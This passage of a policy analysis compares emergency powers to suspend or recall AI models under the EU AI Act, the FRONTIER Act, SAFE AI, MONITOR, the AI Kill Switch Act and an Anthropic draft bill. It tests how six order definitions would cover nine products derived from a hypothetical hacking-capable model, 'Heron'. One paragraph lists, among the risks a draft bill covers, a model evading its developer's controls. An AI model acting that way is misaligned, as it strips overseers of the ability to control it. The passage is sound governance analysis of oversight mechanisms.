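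| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Under revision |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy was preparing another such bill and that the Senate had no timetable for voting on it.

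### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is effectively an order.

The covered class is wide enough to include general-purpose models below the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission could act against a small but dangerous student model. The grounds for a recall are also wide. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks for measures to reduce a risk, but Article 93 requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate.

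The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, but not for models. Recalling a system means getting it back from the businesses that use it, or disabling it. Alder could disable Heron by closing its API, but it couldn't disable copies others had downloaded. Article 93 doesn't specify whether recalling Heron would extend to versions that customers had fine-tuned. It also doesn't mention training or internal use, or set a maximum duration.

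The Commission would therefore have to settle most of these points in each decision. It can first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding, so Alder might keep Heron on the market by committing to a stronger filter. Alder could also challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can suspend the decision while they consider the case.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

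The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers much less but sets out the procedure in far more detail. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

An emergency order under the July text starts as a provisional order and can become a final one. If Alder waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, the process could run like this:

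| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves Alder with a provisional order against Heron |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for Alder to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 44 | Last full day on which the Secretary can issue a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if there is no final order |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

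The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at that time. After three renewals, Heron could have been off for 404 days.

The gap between days 40 and 45 could cause problems. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and only after deciding the hearing. If officials miss the deadline, Heron can go back on sale, and they usually can't issue a second provisional order. This pushes officials to act in time, but a scheduling mistake could put a dangerous model back on sale.

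Asking for a hearing may also delay Alder's access to a court, since courts can hear most challenges only after a final order. If Alder doesn't ask, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11 but doesn't have to act that early. Alder would then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

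Several important terms are undefined. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence", which could mean a single credible report or a series of tests. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the department has published. But the section on emergency orders doesn't require the department to publish any, and a Secretary who published none would have no assessment to prepare.

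The definition of a frontier developer also contains a simple drafting error. It relies on the computing specifications in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. The drafters probably meant the twelfth definition, since L is the twelfth letter. A court could work this out, but Congress should fix it before a company has $10 million a day at stake.

If officials sue Alder for violating a final order, Alder can't defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid. It could presumably still argue that the order didn't cover the product. Alder might therefore keep selling its subtitle model and learn only in the penalty case whether the words "in substantial part" covered it.

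### Would the bill prevent another June order?

The July text would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

The bill's ban on other restrictions might not have stopped Lutnick's June letter, which relied on export law, because the ban applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. An official could cite espionage instead or, as Lutnick did, give no technical explanation. Anthropic would then have had to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to every emergency restriction on a frontier model, whatever reason officials give, but that would make it harder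 to respond quickly to spying or theft.

A state could still adopt its own suspension power. The July text would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't list shutdown orders. California may be the first to try. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that state recommendations from November call for a power to order immediate shutdowns, and that the governor-elect plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. If California's order covered distilled models and the federal one didn't, Alder would have to compare the two definitions for every product.

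### The other American proposals

The SAFE AI Act uses simpler grounds for an emergency order. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Most people would say that a model likely to cause 40 deaths next week fits this description, but those deaths alone wouldn't reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The simpler wording also gives officials more discretion. Bureau of AI objects that the bill's summary doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

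Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the new bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. However, most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, while emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Until then, officials might have to decide what counts as a serious danger without the tests and standards meant to help them.

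The bill would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models improve, or how much it invests in developing them. Such an order could leave Heron on sale while restricting work on its successor. Officials would need a reliable way to measure improvement, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one model passes one test.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a suspension power, Heron stays on sale until officials find a danger, but under a licensing law it stays off the market until officials approve it. Licensing might therefore keep a company from ever launching a doubtful product that it would otherwise have launched and later withdrawn.

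Under licensing, modified copies are a routine problem. If every change to the weights needed approval and Alder updated Heron weekly, it would file 52 applications a year. If no change needed approval, Alder could get Heron approved and then remove its safety training. A sensible rule would exempt compression and small repairs if Alder repeated the safety tests and kept the results.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Its coverage depends on computing costs and company revenue. If Congress passed both this bill and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile them, because under the FRONTIER Act no other law authorizes an emergency restriction for catastrophic risk unless that law expressly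 refers to the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would give the decision to a judge instead of an official. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says the judge would sit in Washington, D.C.

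The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On that description, the government couldn't use this power against a model solely for helping someone make a chemical weapon. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order in that case if the help wasn't publicly available.

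Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes the court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on. That makes the comparison one-sided, although the judge would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk.

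If officials had to go to court first, Alder could ask the judge to clarify which products the order covered before anything stopped, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might wait more than a month for a decision. But if a model were already attacking hospitals, even two days of argument could be too long. Congress could combine the approaches by letting officials stop a named model immediately but requiring a judge's approval within a few days to keep it off.

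The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. By contrast, none of the three new congressional bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Nine products and six definitions

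To compare the six bases directly, suppose officials discover that Heron can break into hospital networks and write six alternative orders:

- **Name:** "Heron"
- **Compute:** every general-purpose model whose weights took more than 10^26 operations to train, whoever did the training
- **Capability:** every model that completes at least 100 of the 200 hacking tasks
- **Descent:** Heron, its modified copies, and students trained after service of the order
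- **Developer:** every model that Alder makes
- **Use:** every product that lets a model run commands on outside networks without a person's approval

The nine products are:

- Heron itself
- Osprey, which is Heron under another name
- Heron Lite, a compressed copy
- a hospital's fine-tuned copy, which runs on locked computers
- Wren, the student that Alder trained with 10^25 operations before the order
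- Wren 2, a student that Alder trained in the same way after the order
- Egret, an equally capable model that Birch trained from scratch
- the medical records app that sends requests to Heron through the API
- an Alder model that looks for tumors in medical scans

Assume Heron, Osprey, Heron Lite, both students and Egret would pass the hacking test, and that their developers offer each one in a chat app and a coding agent. Nobody has tested the hospital's copy.

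| Product | Name | Compute | Capability | Descent | Developer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Osprey | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Heron Lite | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hospital's copy | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Wren | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Wren 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
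| Egret | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Records app | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Scan model | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

"Partly" means that the coding agent has to stop running unapproved commands, but the chat app can continue. "Indirectly" means that the order doesn't cover the records app, but the app stops working because Heron no longer answers its requests. The app's maker could switch to another model if the order left one available.

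Defining the covered systems by capability gives the best results, since the order covers all six models that can hack and leaves the scan model alone. But the table assumes that officials have tested every model. On the first day, they might have results only for Heron. Those results would also apply to Osprey, which has identical weights, once officials discovered that it was Heron under a new name. The other five models (the hospital's copy, Heron Lite, Wren, Wren 2 and Egret) would still need tests. If each test took three weeks and officials could run two at a time, testing would take nine weeks, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have lapsed by then.

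An order that defines the covered systems by descent works sooner, because Alder can list most of the covered models from its records. However, it misses Wren because of the date and Egret because Birch built it independently. An order that defines them by developer covers Wren, but it also shuts down a harmless tool for finding tumors.

The compute order wrongly covers the hospital's copy, which criminals can't reach, and misses Wren, which anyone can use. It would also stop every other company's general-purpose models above the threshold, whether or not they could hack. The use order treats Heron and Egret alike without anyone having to trace or test them, but it depends on detecting unapproved commands.

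An order naming Heron under the July text of the U.S. House bill would have the same results as the descent order. Officials would need a separate order for Egret, and could issue one only if Egret's training had used more than 10^26 operations. They probably couldn't suspend Wren at all.

The EU's power has no compute minimum, so it could apply to Wren and Egret, but the Commission would have to identify them. Wren would probably cost too little to meet the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million minimum if that minimum applies to each model. Training it on H100 chips at the Commission's assumed speed would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or roughly $11 million at $2 per chip-hour.

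### An order with several layers

No single basis covers the right products on the first day, so an order could start with the model officials have tested and add others as they learn more. For example:

> Alder must stop offering the model that was answering requests to "heron-1" when Alder received this order, under any name and through any seller. The same applies to any model that Alder or anyone else has made by changing that model's weights, and to any Alder model listed in the annex. Officials may add a model to the annex if it passes the attached hacking test. Until they have tested a student of Heron, they may add it on written evidence that it probably has the same ability. The records app may keep using Heron if it cannot run commands on a network. Alder may ask an independent panel to review this order or its effect on a particular product, and the panel must decide within ten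 days. This order ends after 45 days unless officials renew it on new evidence.

The statute behind the order needs a filter that lets most companies know they can't receive an order. The 10^26 threshold does this well, but it would prevent officials from adding Wren to the annex. Congress could extend the filter to models distilled from those above the threshold, and to other models that officials have tested and found equally dangerous. Smaller developers would then be less sure whether they could receive an order, so officials should have to notify them individually before any duty applies.

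Naming the model makes the order quick to apply, as it was in June, and the wording of line 1 also covers Osprey. But officials must already know which model is dangerous. A secret model used only inside Alder wouldn't have a public identifier, so officials would need Alder's internal records, and the order would also have to restrict internal use.

Line 2 stops Alder from avoiding the order through small changes, but the burden falls mostly on customers with harmless fine-tuned versions. It may not bind a customer that runs its own copy independently, so officials would have to decide quickly whether such copies are dangerous enough to justify separate action against their owners.

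The annex solves the problem of Wren, and officials can accept written evidence at first, so they don't have to wait for a test. But a harmless student may stay off until they have tested it. Alder could ask for a review, and officials would have to remove the student if it failed the test.

Egret should get its own order, because Birch had no part in the first one and needs a chance to respond. Leaving Egret on sale would let attackers switch to it, and would reward Birch with Alder's customers. But if ten companies have equally capable models, suspending them all could do far more damage to hospitals and other customers than suspending Heron alone. In that case, officials might do better to restrict unapproved network commands in every product and leave the models running.

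Having to consider equivalents would also discourage officials from singling out one company. Under a layered order, Lutnick would have had to test Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, then either act against those models or explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous. That would have been more work than sending a letter with two names, though officials could have stopped Fable 5 first and tested the others later.

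The exemption in line 4 keeps the records app running, but Alder must leave part of its service on and check that nobody uses the app to get into the rest. Officials could exempt other low-risk uses on similar conditions, or give hospitals two days to switch models, since the FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline for compliance. An order limited to deployment wouldn't stop an outside laboratory from checking Alder's repairs, because the Act's definition of deployment doesn't include sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it.

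A quick appeal limits the damage from a mistaken order. Suppose turning off Heron costs Alder and its customers $20 million a day. If the order is wrong, reversing it on day 10 instead of day 40 saves $600 million. If one order in five is wrong, the average saving is $120 million per order. But a panel with less time may also let a dangerous model back into use. If the shorter deadline raised the chance of that by one percentage point per order, and the model then did $12 billion in damage, the average loss would also be $120 million. The best deadline therefore depends on how dangerous the model might be. Ten days may be reasonable for a disputed product such as the subtitle model, while a model that could help cause a pandemic might justify a longer hearing.

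The panel should also be independent of the officials who issued the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final determination. An independent panel would cost money and need members with security clearances, but it would be more willing to say that officials had tested the wrong model or misunderstood a product.

An expiry date makes officials review the definition before it becomes outdated. By day 45, they should have better evidence about Wren and the hospital's copy, and can renew the order only for the models that still need to be covered. Anthropic's two models were under restrictions for 18 days in June, so 45 days may be enough to repair a filter, but perhaps not to fix a danger in the weights. In that case, Alder could wait for the order to expire, and Heron would return unchanged unless officials renewed the order on time.
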